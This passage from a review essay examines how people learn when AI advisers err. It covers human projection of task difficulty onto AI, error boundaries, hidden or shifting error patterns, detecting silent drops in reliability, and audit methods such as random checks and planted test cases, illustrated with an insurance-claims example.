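Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study the second reason. They argue that people treat what is hard for humans as a cue to what is hard for AI, which they call human projection. Their model has two parts. In the first, a person assumes that whoever attempts the tasks, human or AI, has a single level of ability, and that success is more likely with higher ability and easier tasks. Success is therefore stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence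 of low ability when the task is easy. Standardised school tests use models of this kind to estimate students' ability.

Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 80% and 20% right. Before seeing any results, we should expect the solver to get a hard problem right 40% of the time. The table shows how one result changes that expectation.

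| Result on one problem | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 24% |

These inferences are sound if "easy" and "hard" mean the same for the solver as for the person judging it. The second part of the model says that people partly assume they do:

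perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If λ is above 0 and different tasks are hard for the AI than for people, a person will draw the wrong conclusions from the AI's successes and failures, even if her reasoning is otherwise perfect.

### Mathematics problems and a parenting chatbot

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty was no guide to AI performance. They gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test to online participants and to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on those people found easy and those they found hard. (Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim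 that this is true of newer models.)

Other participants estimated how likely ChatGPT was to have solved particular problems. Their average estimate fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to 65% for the hardest. In a separate group, the average estimate for a randomly chosen person fell from about 85% to 30%. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the estimates of the tenth of this group who were most optimistic about people fell at nearly the same rate as the estimates about ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have thought of ChatGPT as a human who is very good at mathematics.

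Each participant then learned whether the solver had succeeded on one problem, either easy or hard, and revised an estimate about a different, hard problem. The regressions imply that a success by ChatGPT on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. The screen showed whether each answer was right, so these differences did not depend on people's ability to spot errors.

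The smaller effect after failures matters here because it corresponds to Madhavan and colleagues' finding. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise more between similar problems. The estimate always concerned a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one might have seemed less relevant.

Projection can also keep people from finding the best way to divide work between humans and AI. If someone believes in a single scale of ability and fully projects human difficulty onto AI, she will expect an AI that beats humans at one of two kinds of task to beat them at the other too. In theory, she will end up using the AI for everything or for nothing.

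Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with problems that were best divided between humans and an AI, with humans taking the easy ones and the AI the hard ones. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or the AI, and saw after each whether the one they chose had solved it. They then decided who would solve a final set of easy and hard problems. For 59 participants, the AI was named Morgan and appeared to type its answers, while for 58 others it was a "black box".

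In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI for hard problems and humans for easy ones, and 73% of the black-box group made it, compared with 55% of the Morgan group. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black-box group also used the AI for everything less often, but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of improvement to people misjudging which set of problems was harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

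Most people in both groups chose the AI for one kind of problem and humans for the other, which full projection rules out. With the two kinds clearly labelled, sixty outcomes were enough for them to learn that the AI was better at only one. Those who used the AI for everything lost little, since they could expect 66% correct answers instead of 72%. Using only humans would have given about 50%.

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents. Dewey matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked, so its typical error is a good answer to a different question. Someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might read about where in the car to install one, or about the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a human could more easily have made the first mistake.

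Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were good and the last two were useless. One group saw errors that a reasonable person might have made, and the other saw less reasonable errors in reply to the same questions. The less reasonable errors reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more, than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw the less reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. In the next three weeks, 1.3% (about six people) used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% (about 15).

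Differences in how easily participants noticed the errors could explain part of this result. Nobody told them that the last two answers were wrong, and advice about installing a car seat is easier to mistake for a helpful reply than advice about baby food. In a separate survey, parents rated both kinds of answer equally useless, but the instructions had warned them that some answers only looked useful at a glance. Dreyfuss and Raux urged participants in the main experiment to read carefully and highlighted the last two questions, but some may still have missed the more reasonable errors. The mathematics experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that people draw different conclusions from errors they know about.

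### Easy failures that barely changed use

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people from using AI more than errors on hard ones. They cite Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people considered a model less accurate if it failed on tasks described as "easy". But their own experiment, with 577 American adults, showed no clear difference in use between the two kinds of error.

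Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of boxes and arrows. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven with a fork or another complication. The tool failed on either the simplest one, three or five diagrams or the most complex one, three or five. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, then read a summary of the tool's performance.

In the second phase, participants could pay to use the tool on new diagrams and would earn 50 cents for each success. They bid the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool. Their best strategy was to bid exactly what using the tool was worth.

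The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .16). On a questionnaire about how useful people expect AI to be, errors on easy diagrams lowered scores more than errors on hard ones did (p = .036). This difference is also uncertain, because both p-values come from one-sided tests and a two-sided test would give about .07 for the questionnaire.

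In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely if ever read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but other participants did not. Perhaps people who follow AI already expect it to fail at simple things.

### Why the results might differ

Failures on easy tasks may change people's beliefs about an AI more than their use of it. Anthis and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation, and it fits their questionnaire. It fits the parenting experiment less well, because unreasonable errors there also made people less likely to choose the chatbot.

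The bids may have been too insensitive to detect an effect of failures on easy tasks. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Actual bids fell by only six cents, rather than 20. The bids also reflected people's doubts about themselves, since they had to write their own instructions for the tool, and perhaps a dislike of gambling. If failures on easy tasks lowered people's expectations by five points, as in the mathematics experiment, bids should fall by at most 2.5 cents. Given how little bids responded to errors, the drop might be less than one cent. Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about five cents.

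People may also have learned which diagrams the tool failed on. They saw the diagrams in order of complexity, so it was easy to notice that the tool failed on the simple ones. Someone who noticed this should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. The new diagrams were a mixture, so her average bid could end up close to that of someone who had learned the opposite pattern. The average bids therefore can't show whether people learned the pattern, but separate averages for simple and complex diagrams could. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on beliefs, people saw only one result, which can't reveal a pattern, so they had to rely on what they assumed about difficulty.

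The tasks also differed. Fewer than one in ten people got the easy mathematics problems wrong, while over three quarters got the hard ones wrong. The difference in difficulty between drawing three boxes and drawing seven seems smaller, and people may not see diagrams as a test of ability the way they see mathematics.

Anthis and colleagues propose that reliance depends on alignment, which is how well an AI's strengths and weaknesses match what people expect. They also think it depends on clarity, which is how certain people are about where those strengths and weaknesses lie. A calculator far outperforms people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the pattern of errors was about equally easy to recognise whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams, so clarity was probably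 similar. To separate the effects of alignment and clarity, Anthis and colleagues suggest tying errors to something people seldom notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect this lack of clarity to reduce reliance more than failures on easy tasks do.

### From one task to the next

Many AI systems now handle very different tasks in one conversation, so a person's experience with one task can affect what she expects on another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied this with 240 people across 7,200 trials. Each person worked with the same simulated AI on three tasks in random order. The AI was right on 30% of grammar-checking items, 60% of trip-planning items and 90% of questions about pictures.

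Each task had ten trials. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or delegated to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Before the first trial and after every trial, they stated how likely they thought the AI was to be right.

People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. Some of this could reflect general optimism about AI rather than experience, although the three-point figure comes from a model that allows for such differences between people. The AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, but not when the analysis also included what people had come to believe. Because the order of tasks was random, the link with accuracy is better evidence that experience on one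 task affected estimates on the next.

Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. Biswas and colleagues used a version of the rule that works like Trattner's formula, except that the person's own starting estimate replaces the stated accuracy and counts as *S* observed cases. To find *S*, they asked people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Because this benchmark depends on people's own predictions, they may have been too cautious in the task, or they may have exaggerated beforehand how much a single result would sway them.

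Slow revision makes a mistaken starting belief last longer. Suppose someone enters the grammar task expecting 80% accuracy, with *S* at 10, and the AI gets three of ten items right. By Bayes' rule, she should then expect 55%. If she revises only half as far as the rule requires after each item, she will still expect about 66%, more than twice the AI's actual score of 30%.

Higher estimates made people more likely to delegate, and confidence in their own ability made them less likely to. An estimate ten points higher went with roughly 17% to 20% higher odds of delegating, enough to move someone who would otherwise delegate half the time to about 54%. This is another reason a modest change in belief, such as the one after a failure on an easy problem, might be hard to detect in what people do.

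### When generalising is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, because an AI's accuracy can vary so much from one task to another. This seems too strict. Someone who has seen a system do badly at grammar has learned something about how good the system is, and has no other evidence about how well it plans travel.

How much she should carry over depends on how accuracy on the two tasks is related across AI systems. If systems that do well on one tend to do well on the other, and accuracy varies equally on both, her best estimate is

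average accuracy on the new task + ρ × (this system's accuracy on the old task − average accuracy on the old task)

where ρ is the correlation between the two accuracies. Carrying over three or four points in ten is then right if ρ is 0.3 or 0.4. It is too much if the tasks have little in common, and too little if success on both depends on the same skill. In the experiment, the right amount was actually negative. An AI that had just been right 90% of the time would average 45% on the other two tasks, and one that had been right 30% of the time would average 75%. But participants had no way of knowing that the experimenters had fixed the three accuracies in advance.

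People seem to distinguish between related and unrelated tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Vafa and colleagues in which people used a language model's performance in mathematics to draw conclusions about its performance in physics, but not in literature.

Trusting an AI less on hard problems because it failed an easy one is reasonable to the extent that the problems people find hard in that field are also hard for the AI. In the insurance office, assuming this would help the overseer. Handwriting is hard for people to read, so she might distrust the adviser on handwritten claims, where it is in fact weak, before seeing any outcomes. But suppose the adviser's weakness were instead typed claims with the day and month in an unusual order, which any clerk can understand. She would be unlikely to suspect the dates, and the first such error she noticed might make her doubt the adviser in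 general. If she then decided every claim herself, her accuracy would fall from 83% to 75%.

Some people generalise from one AI system to others. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In another experiment, by Manoli and colleagues, harmful behaviour by one AI lowered people's moral opinion of AI systems in general more than harmful behaviour by one person lowered their moral opinion of people in general. One adviser's failure is weak evidence about another if they share only the label "AI", but better evidence if both run on the same underlying model.

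## Error patterns that are partly hidden

So far, the handwriting tag has always been on the insurance overseer's screen, even if she overlooked it. Other failures are harder to find because the cue that predicts them may be in a document she rarely opens, nobody may have recorded it, or an update may move the failures to another kind of claim.

| What is hidden | Example | What outcomes can teach |
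|---|---|---|
| A cue on the screen goes unnoticed | The tag is tiny | What the cue means, once she attends to it |
| A cue appears only on inspection | There is no tag, but the scanned form shows the handwriting | What the cue means, from the claims she has inspected |
| No available cue predicts the errors | She sees only figures copied from the form | How often the adviser fails on average |
| The pattern changes | An update moves the errors to other claims | The new pattern, after a delay in which old outcomes mislead her |

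When a user overlooks a cue, all the information she needs is on the screen, though a larger cue may overshadow the one she missed. In the other situations, paying closer attention to the screen is not enough.

### The error boundary

In *Beyond Accuracy*, an influential early paper on this problem, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define an AI's error boundary as a function that takes each case and the AI's answer and returns whether the answer is correct. A person's mental model of the boundary is her own version of that function, which can use only the features she can see.

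They expected three things to affect how well people learn the boundary. The first is whether the boundary is parsimonious, meaning that a short rule describes it. The second is whether it is stochastic, meaning that the rule separates errors from correct answers only imperfectly. The third is the number of features each case has, since more features allow more possible rules.

To test this, they built a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned four cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, because the experimenters had generated the right answers at random, so they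 had to learn when Marvin failed in order to earn money.

On average, workers came closer to the best policy as they played. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more features. For a given number of features, they earned more when the combination was more specific. This may not reflect better learning, because Marvin fails less often when the combination is more specific. If each feature has two equally common values, for example, a quarter of objects are small circles but only an eighth are small red circles.

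Randomness mattered most when it occurred both inside and outside the rule. In two conditions, Marvin was always right outside the rule and wrong 85% or 70% of the time inside it. Workers in these conditions made better choices over time, though more randomness made learning harder. In another condition, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the rule and 15% of the time outside it, and the share of workers who chose the best action stayed close to half.

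The payments may explain part of this. When Marvin never failed outside the rule, accepting its advice there earned four cents each time. When it failed 15% of the time, accepting earned only one cent on average, so a worker who never trusted Marvin lost little. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, probably including some honest workers who had failed to learn.

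The insurance adviser also has a two-sided boundary. It is wrong on 45% of handwritten claims and 10% of typed ones, so the rule "handwritten" separates its errors from its correct answers less cleanly than any rule in the game. Researchers have done little to follow up this work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that few earlier studies compared how different patterns of AI errors affect human-AI teams.

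### Cues that take a closer look

Suppose the insurer drops the handwriting tag, so the overseer has to open each scanned form to see whether a claim is handwritten. If she opens every form and rejects the advice on the handwritten ones, she still gets 87% of claims right. But for every 100 forms she opens, she makes four more correct decisions than she would by following all the advice.

The confidence label now helps her choose which forms to open first. If she opens the 50 low-confidence forms in every 100 claims, she gains 2.5 correct decisions, compared with 1.5 from opening the 50 high-confidence forms. Rejecting low-confidence advice outright still lowers her accuracy.

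She can learn how handwriting relates to errors only from claims where she knows the outcome and has seen the form. If she opens one form in ten at random, she needs ten times as many claims to learn as much. If she opens forms only after she hears of an error, she won't know how common handwriting is among the other claims.

People may also fail to learn what is worth inspecting. In Wang and colleagues' study, students improved little at choosing which box to open when the informative one was only moderately reliable. An overseer who opens a few forms and sees no clear benefit may stop before opening enough to notice the pattern.

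Only people with the right skills can see some cues. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a question-answering game to study what people learn about a translation system's errors. People who were fluent or intermediate in the source language improved consistently with experience, while those with only basic knowledge struggled. Missing content and words the system had confused with similar-sounding ones were the most noticeable cues. Topic-related errors remained the hardest to detect.

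A transcript of the original speech helped people form an accurate picture of the system, perhaps because they could check the translation against the source. Highlighting suspected errors encouraged over-reliance, possibly because people assumed that anything not highlighted was correct.

### When no cue predicts the errors

Suppose next that a clerk copies every form into a database and the overseer never sees the originals. The adviser still does badly on handwritten claims, but the overseer can't tell which claims were handwritten. To her, the errors look random except for their weak relation to the confidence label. She can still learn that the adviser is right 83% of the time, which is enough for her to know she should follow it. After a hundred outcomes, her estimate of that figure would typically be off by about four points.

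Whether an AI's errors look random depends on what the person can see. Bansal and colleagues use the term "representation mismatch" for situations where cases that differ for the AI look the same to the person. Other errors may be unpredictable for everyone, because the outcome depends on something no one has measured. The person can't tell from outcome feedback alone which kind of error she is seeing.

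But it can lead her to find patterns that don't exist. If she compares the adviser's errors with 20 useless cues, and each has a 5% chance of looking related to the errors by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A rule based on that cue would lead her to reject advice on claims where the adviser is right 83% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. She should test any new rule on claims she didn't use to find it.

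### Feedback that is wrong

So far, every outcome the overseer received was correct. In practice, an investigator may wrongly decide that a valid claim was fraudulent. If such mistakes are random, they weaken a pattern but do not reverse it. Suppose the record of whether the advice was right is wrong for a random 10% of claims. The adviser will then appear right on 82% of typed claims and 54% of handwritten ones, a gap of 28 points instead of 35. The overseer would need more claims to find the pattern, but she would still reach the right policy.

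Mistakes that depend on the kind of claim are more dangerous. If the investigator has trouble with the same handwriting and overlooks half of the adviser's errors on those claims, the adviser will appear to be right on 77.5% of them. That is above the overseer's own 75%, so going by the record, she should follow advice she would do better to reject. More outcomes of this kind would only make her more confident in that mistaken conclusion.

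Learners face another problem when they can't be sure which situation they are in, as Ez zizi and colleagues (2022) discuss. A surprising result may mean that they should change their expectations about that situation, or that they misidentified it. If the environment can change without notice, the result may also mean that it has changed. For example, an overseer who sees wrong advice on a claim she took to be typed may have misjudged the adviser's reliability on typed claims, overlooked some handwriting, or received advice from a new version of the adviser.

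### Updates that move the errors

An update that makes an adviser more accurate can make its user less accurate. Suppose the overseer has learned to reject the advice on handwritten claims and is right on 87% of all claims. The insurer then installs an update that raises the adviser's accuracy on handwritten claims from 55% to 95% but lowers it on typed claims from 90% to 85%. The adviser's overall accuracy rises from 83% to 87%. If the overseer still rejects its advice on handwritten claims, her accuracy falls from 87% to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 75% = 83%.

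*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a related 2019 paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, showed that this can happen when an update isn't compatible with what users have learned. It measures compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. That share is at most 95% in the insurance example, so a fairly high score doesn't rule out harm. The paper proposes training new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, though this may reduce the accuracy gained from the update.

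The insurer can also tell the overseer about the update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update that lowered its performance. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that even a simple notice of an update can help repair trust after failures. But such a notice doesn't tell the overseer which of her rules are out of date, and in this example she needs to know that the handwriting problem is gone.

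### Learning that a cue has changed

People can follow changes in what cues mean, at least when they see the outcomes. In three experiments by Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010, *Learning in a changing environment*), the relations between cues and outcomes changed during the session. Participants responded to both abrupt and gradual changes, and there was no evidence that they adapted to the two differently. They also had good insight into what they had learned.

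Speekenbrink and Shanks asked whether people learn a general relation between cue and outcome or predict each case from similar cases they remember. Their third experiment, designed to separate these possibilities, gave more support to the general relation. Learning this way would help an overseer after an update that affected all claims, because a few outcomes would change her expectations for claims she hadn't yet seen. After an update that affected only one kind of claim, it could lead her to change her expectations for the unaffected kinds too.

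Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, start from the principle that surprises caused by a real change should count for more than surprises caused by noise. The overseer could apply this to surprising errors by raising her learning rate when a change seems likely and lowering it afterwards. She would then adjust quickly without reacting to every run of luck, but she has to recognise when a change is likely.

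*Doubting what you already know* illustrates why noise makes that difficult. Its 58 participants saw three arrows on each trial and predicted whether a target would appear on the left or the right. They knew that one arrow was the relevant cue and that the cue would occasionally switch to a different arrow. The relevant arrow was always correct in one condition and correct 75% of the time in the other. Each condition had 88 trials, with one unannounced switch near the middle.

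One failure proves that something has changed if the relevant arrow has always been right, but failures are normal if it is right 75% of the time. Suppose an arrow that has become irrelevant is right half the time. Each failure then doubles the odds that the change has happened (0.5 / 0.25), and each success reduces them by a third (0.5 / 0.75). Three failures in a row multiply the odds by eight, but if a change was very unlikely to begin with, it may still be unlikely afterwards.

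People seem to give too little weight to this background information. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students watched sequences of ten red or blue balls and judged after each ball whether the computer had switched from a mostly red bin to a mostly blue one. The students knew how likely a switch was and how strongly a ball's colour indicated the bin. After two blue balls, the correct probability that a switch had happened could be as low as 17% if switches were rare and colour was a weak clue, but it was over 90% if switches were common and colour was a strong clue.

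The students' judgments differed less between such conditions than they should have. People tend to over-react when changes are rare and signals are noisy, and under-react when changes are common and signals precise. Twenty rounds of practice reduced this pattern only modestly, although the students found out after each round which bin every ball had come from. Average performance didn't improve, but students did get better in some conditions with informative colours. Li and colleagues link these differences in improvement partly to how consistent the feedback was, meaning whether the response that would have worked best in one round also worked well in others.

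An insurance overseer usually works with an adviser that rarely changes and outcomes that are noisy, so these results suggest she may be too quick to suspect a change. She also gets the sort of feedback the students had only if someone later tells her when the adviser changed.

People's choices also depend on whether they see the results of options they didn't choose. Avrahami, Kareev and Fiedler (2016), in *The dynamics of choice in a changing world*, changed the values of several options without telling their 427 participants. Those who saw the results of all options showed different patterns of choice from those who saw only the result of the one they chose. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, describe earlier research as showing that people are generally poor at adapting their choices when the values of options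 change.

### Watching for an unannounced drop

In the experiment closest to an overseer's situation, 60 people did a factory inspection task, looking for scratches on smartphone screens with an automated aid. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data. Each person completed 12 scenarios. A scenario began with at least 60 training trials, in which the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and misses in others.

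Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had permanently fallen. Nothing on the screen indicated a drop, and no cue marked the cases where the aid would fail.

Tan and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how likely a person was to have pressed the button by a given trial. They calculated that the drop needed for a 50% chance of a press within 100 trials was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%.

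The 50% point depends partly on how often people report a drop that never happened. It therefore may not show that people are better at noticing a decline in a mediocre aid than in a good one, although Tan and colleagues suggest that a reliable start makes people treat early errors as chance. The table gives a typical participant's probability of reporting a drop within 100 trials, calculated from the fitted model.

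| Actual drop | Aid starting at 75% | Aid starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the 75% aid, people reported a drop 31% of the time even when nothing had changed, so a small drop was enough to bring that rate to 50%. A five-point drop in reliability raised the chance of a report by 37 points with the 75% aid and by 47 points with the 90% aid. This suggests that people were better at telling a real drop from no change when the aid had started out more reliable.

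The statistics of the task could produce this difference without any effect of trust. In 100 trials, an aid that is right 75% of the time makes 25 errors on average, typically give or take about four by chance. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes ten on average, give or take three. Five extra errors are therefore easier to distinguish from chance when the aid is more accurate.

Individual differences were large, and the table's figures are for someone in the middle of the range. With the 75% aid and no drop, a person one standard deviation more inclined than average to press the button would press it about 75% of the time, and a person one standard deviation less inclined would press it about 6% of the time. The model implies that false reports, averaged over everyone, occur in roughly 37% of scenarios with the 75% aid and 17% with the 90% aid.

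The required drop also shrank as people watched for longer. For the 75% aid, it was 18 points after 20 trials and 2.5 after 100. This doesn't show that people became much more sensitive, because the measure counts whether someone has ever pressed the button and so can only rise with time. False reports also rose, from about 2% to 31%, and the effect of the size of the drop did not clearly change over the session (p = .099). The 18-point figure is an extrapolation, since no drop in the experiment exceeded ten points. The published intervals around all these numbers are probably too narrow, because the statistical model treats five readings from the same scenario as separate observations.

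Two thirds of the scenarios in the experiment contained a drop in reliability. Drops would be much rarer in most workplaces, so a larger share of reported drops would be false. Suppose reliability falls by five points in one of every ten batches of 100 cases and otherwise stays the same. If people behaved as in the table, only 20% of the drops they reported for the 75% aid would be real, and 42% of those they reported for the 90% aid.

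### Meeting a rare failure

Other failures are hidden because they are rare. Suppose 2% of claims have a feature that makes the adviser fail 80% of the time, and nobody knows about it. A randomly chosen claim then has a 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% chance of being such a failure. If the insurer checks *n* random claims, the chance of finding none of these failures is 0.984<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at 186 claims. If the check catches only half of the failures, the chance of finding one in a given claim drops to 0.8%, and the insurer must check 373 claims to reach the same threshold.

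Even after 186 claims, the learner has probably not discovered the pattern. The adviser will have made about three of these errors on average. If it is also wrong on 10% of all other claims, it will have made about 18 ordinary errors, and nothing will show the learner that the three belong together.

Someone who suspects that a few of the errors have a common cause still has to work out which of the claims' many features is responsible. If there are 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each present in half of all claims, two failures will match by chance on ten of them on average, three on five, and five on one or two. To have a 95% chance of finding at least three of the rare failures, the insurer must check about 390 claims, or nearly 800 if it notices only half of the failures it checks.

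A person can make many errors before learning when an AI adviser fails, even when the rule is simple. In Bansal and colleagues' game, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else, and each object had only three visible features. After an early loss, one worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Several losses later, she rejected the advice on those too, but then accepted it again on a small red one. She treated all small circles alike only after that mistake. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

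Because the feature is rare, a few errors may be enough to confirm that it is linked to the AI's failures, provided that someone has thought of the link and the records show which claims had the feature. Only 2% of claims have it, so three errors that all share it are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Random checks, planted cases and new cues

Random checks reveal outcomes regardless of what the overseer decided, including those her decisions would otherwise have hidden. They can also find failures that nobody suspected, but they require many cases. An insurer that knew the original accuracy would have to check about 470 claims to detect a drop from 90% to 85% with 95% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a drop from 75% to 70% would take about 860.

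A running count of the checks is likely to be more dependable than the overseer's impression. Tan and colleagues recommend showing people a summary of the aid's recent performance so that they can connect scattered errors, but they did not test this. Lu and Yin's experiment offers some indirect support, because a single accuracy figure changed how much people relied on a model. If the insurer already suspects certain kinds of claim, it can check more of those, as long as it keeps some checks random and doesn't mistake the error rate in its sample for the overall rate.

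An organisation can plant test cases whose correct answer it already knows, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. Planted cases can expose a suspected failure with few checks. If an insurer plants claims with the rare feature, two give a 96% chance of seeing the adviser fail at least once, compared with 186 random checks. If the overseer catches only half of the failures, the insurer needs six. But the insurer has to suspect the feature already. Many planted cases would also make the adviser look worse overall than it is, so the overseer should learn afterwards which ones were planted.

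Planted cases could teach people as well as test them. The nearest evidence comes from Mozannar and colleagues' work with chosen examples, in which about half of the workers correctly identified where the AI failed. This suggests that an insurer should say what the planted cases have in common instead of leaving the overseer to work it out.

When no available cue predicts the AI's errors, she needs a new one to choose between claims. She can look for one by comparing cases that seem alike but have different results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) uses a language model to do this. The model receives examples of an AI's errors and proposes features that distinguish the questions the AI gets wrong from those it gets right. One of the prompts also includes cases the AI got right, which matters because errors alone can point to the wrong cue, as they do in the insurance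 office. A language model can also propose chance patterns, so its suggestions need testing on new cases. And it can't find a feature that isn't in the records, such as the handwriting on forms that have been typed up.

Sometimes the organisation can instead change what the person sees. In partly automated cars, the system may overlook a hazard and give no warning. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, point out that most research has concerned requests for the driver to take over, which the system does not make when it misses a hazard. They study displays intended to help drivers in these situations. An insurer could similarly restore the handwriting tag or attach the original scan.

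After an update, the insurer can run the new version on old claims whose outcomes it knows and sort the results by kind of claim. It can then tell the overseer which of her rules still hold before she makes mistakes by following an outdated one. This works only for kinds of claim the insurer has recorded, and only if new claims resemble the old ones.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to vary cue salience, outcome feedback and a hidden error condition together, though several come close. Hammer and colleagues varied how obvious the relevant features were and how clear the feedback was, but their participants classified invented creatures without an adviser. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* varied the salience of an aid's errors rather than the salience of a cue that predicts them. Anthis and colleagues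 varied which tasks the AI failed on, and called for research on whether people can easily learn the pattern.

Some features might be more noticeable than others, so Bansal and colleagues randomly gave different workers equivalent error patterns based on different features. This kept those differences from distorting their comparisons, but it also meant they did not measure the effect of how noticeable a feature was.

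An experiment could use the insurance office example. One group would see a large handwriting tag, another would see a small one, and a third would have to open the form to find out whether it was handwritten. A fourth would be unable to tell which claims were handwritten. Within each group, some people would learn the outcome of every claim, some would learn it only when they followed the advice, and some would never learn it. Everyone would then decide whether to follow the adviser on new typed and handwritten claims and predict its accuracy on each type, because decisions alone can't show whether someone has found the pattern or just trusts the adviser less.

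Earlier results suggest that, with full feedback, the small tag should delay learning more than prevent it. If people see outcomes only when they follow the advice, those who stop following it on handwritten claims early on should have trouble noticing if this is a mistake, for instance because the adviser has since improved. In the group that can't identify handwritten claims, feedback should improve only estimates of overall accuracy. If people in that group still reported a pattern in the errors, the experiment would also measure how often overseers invent one.
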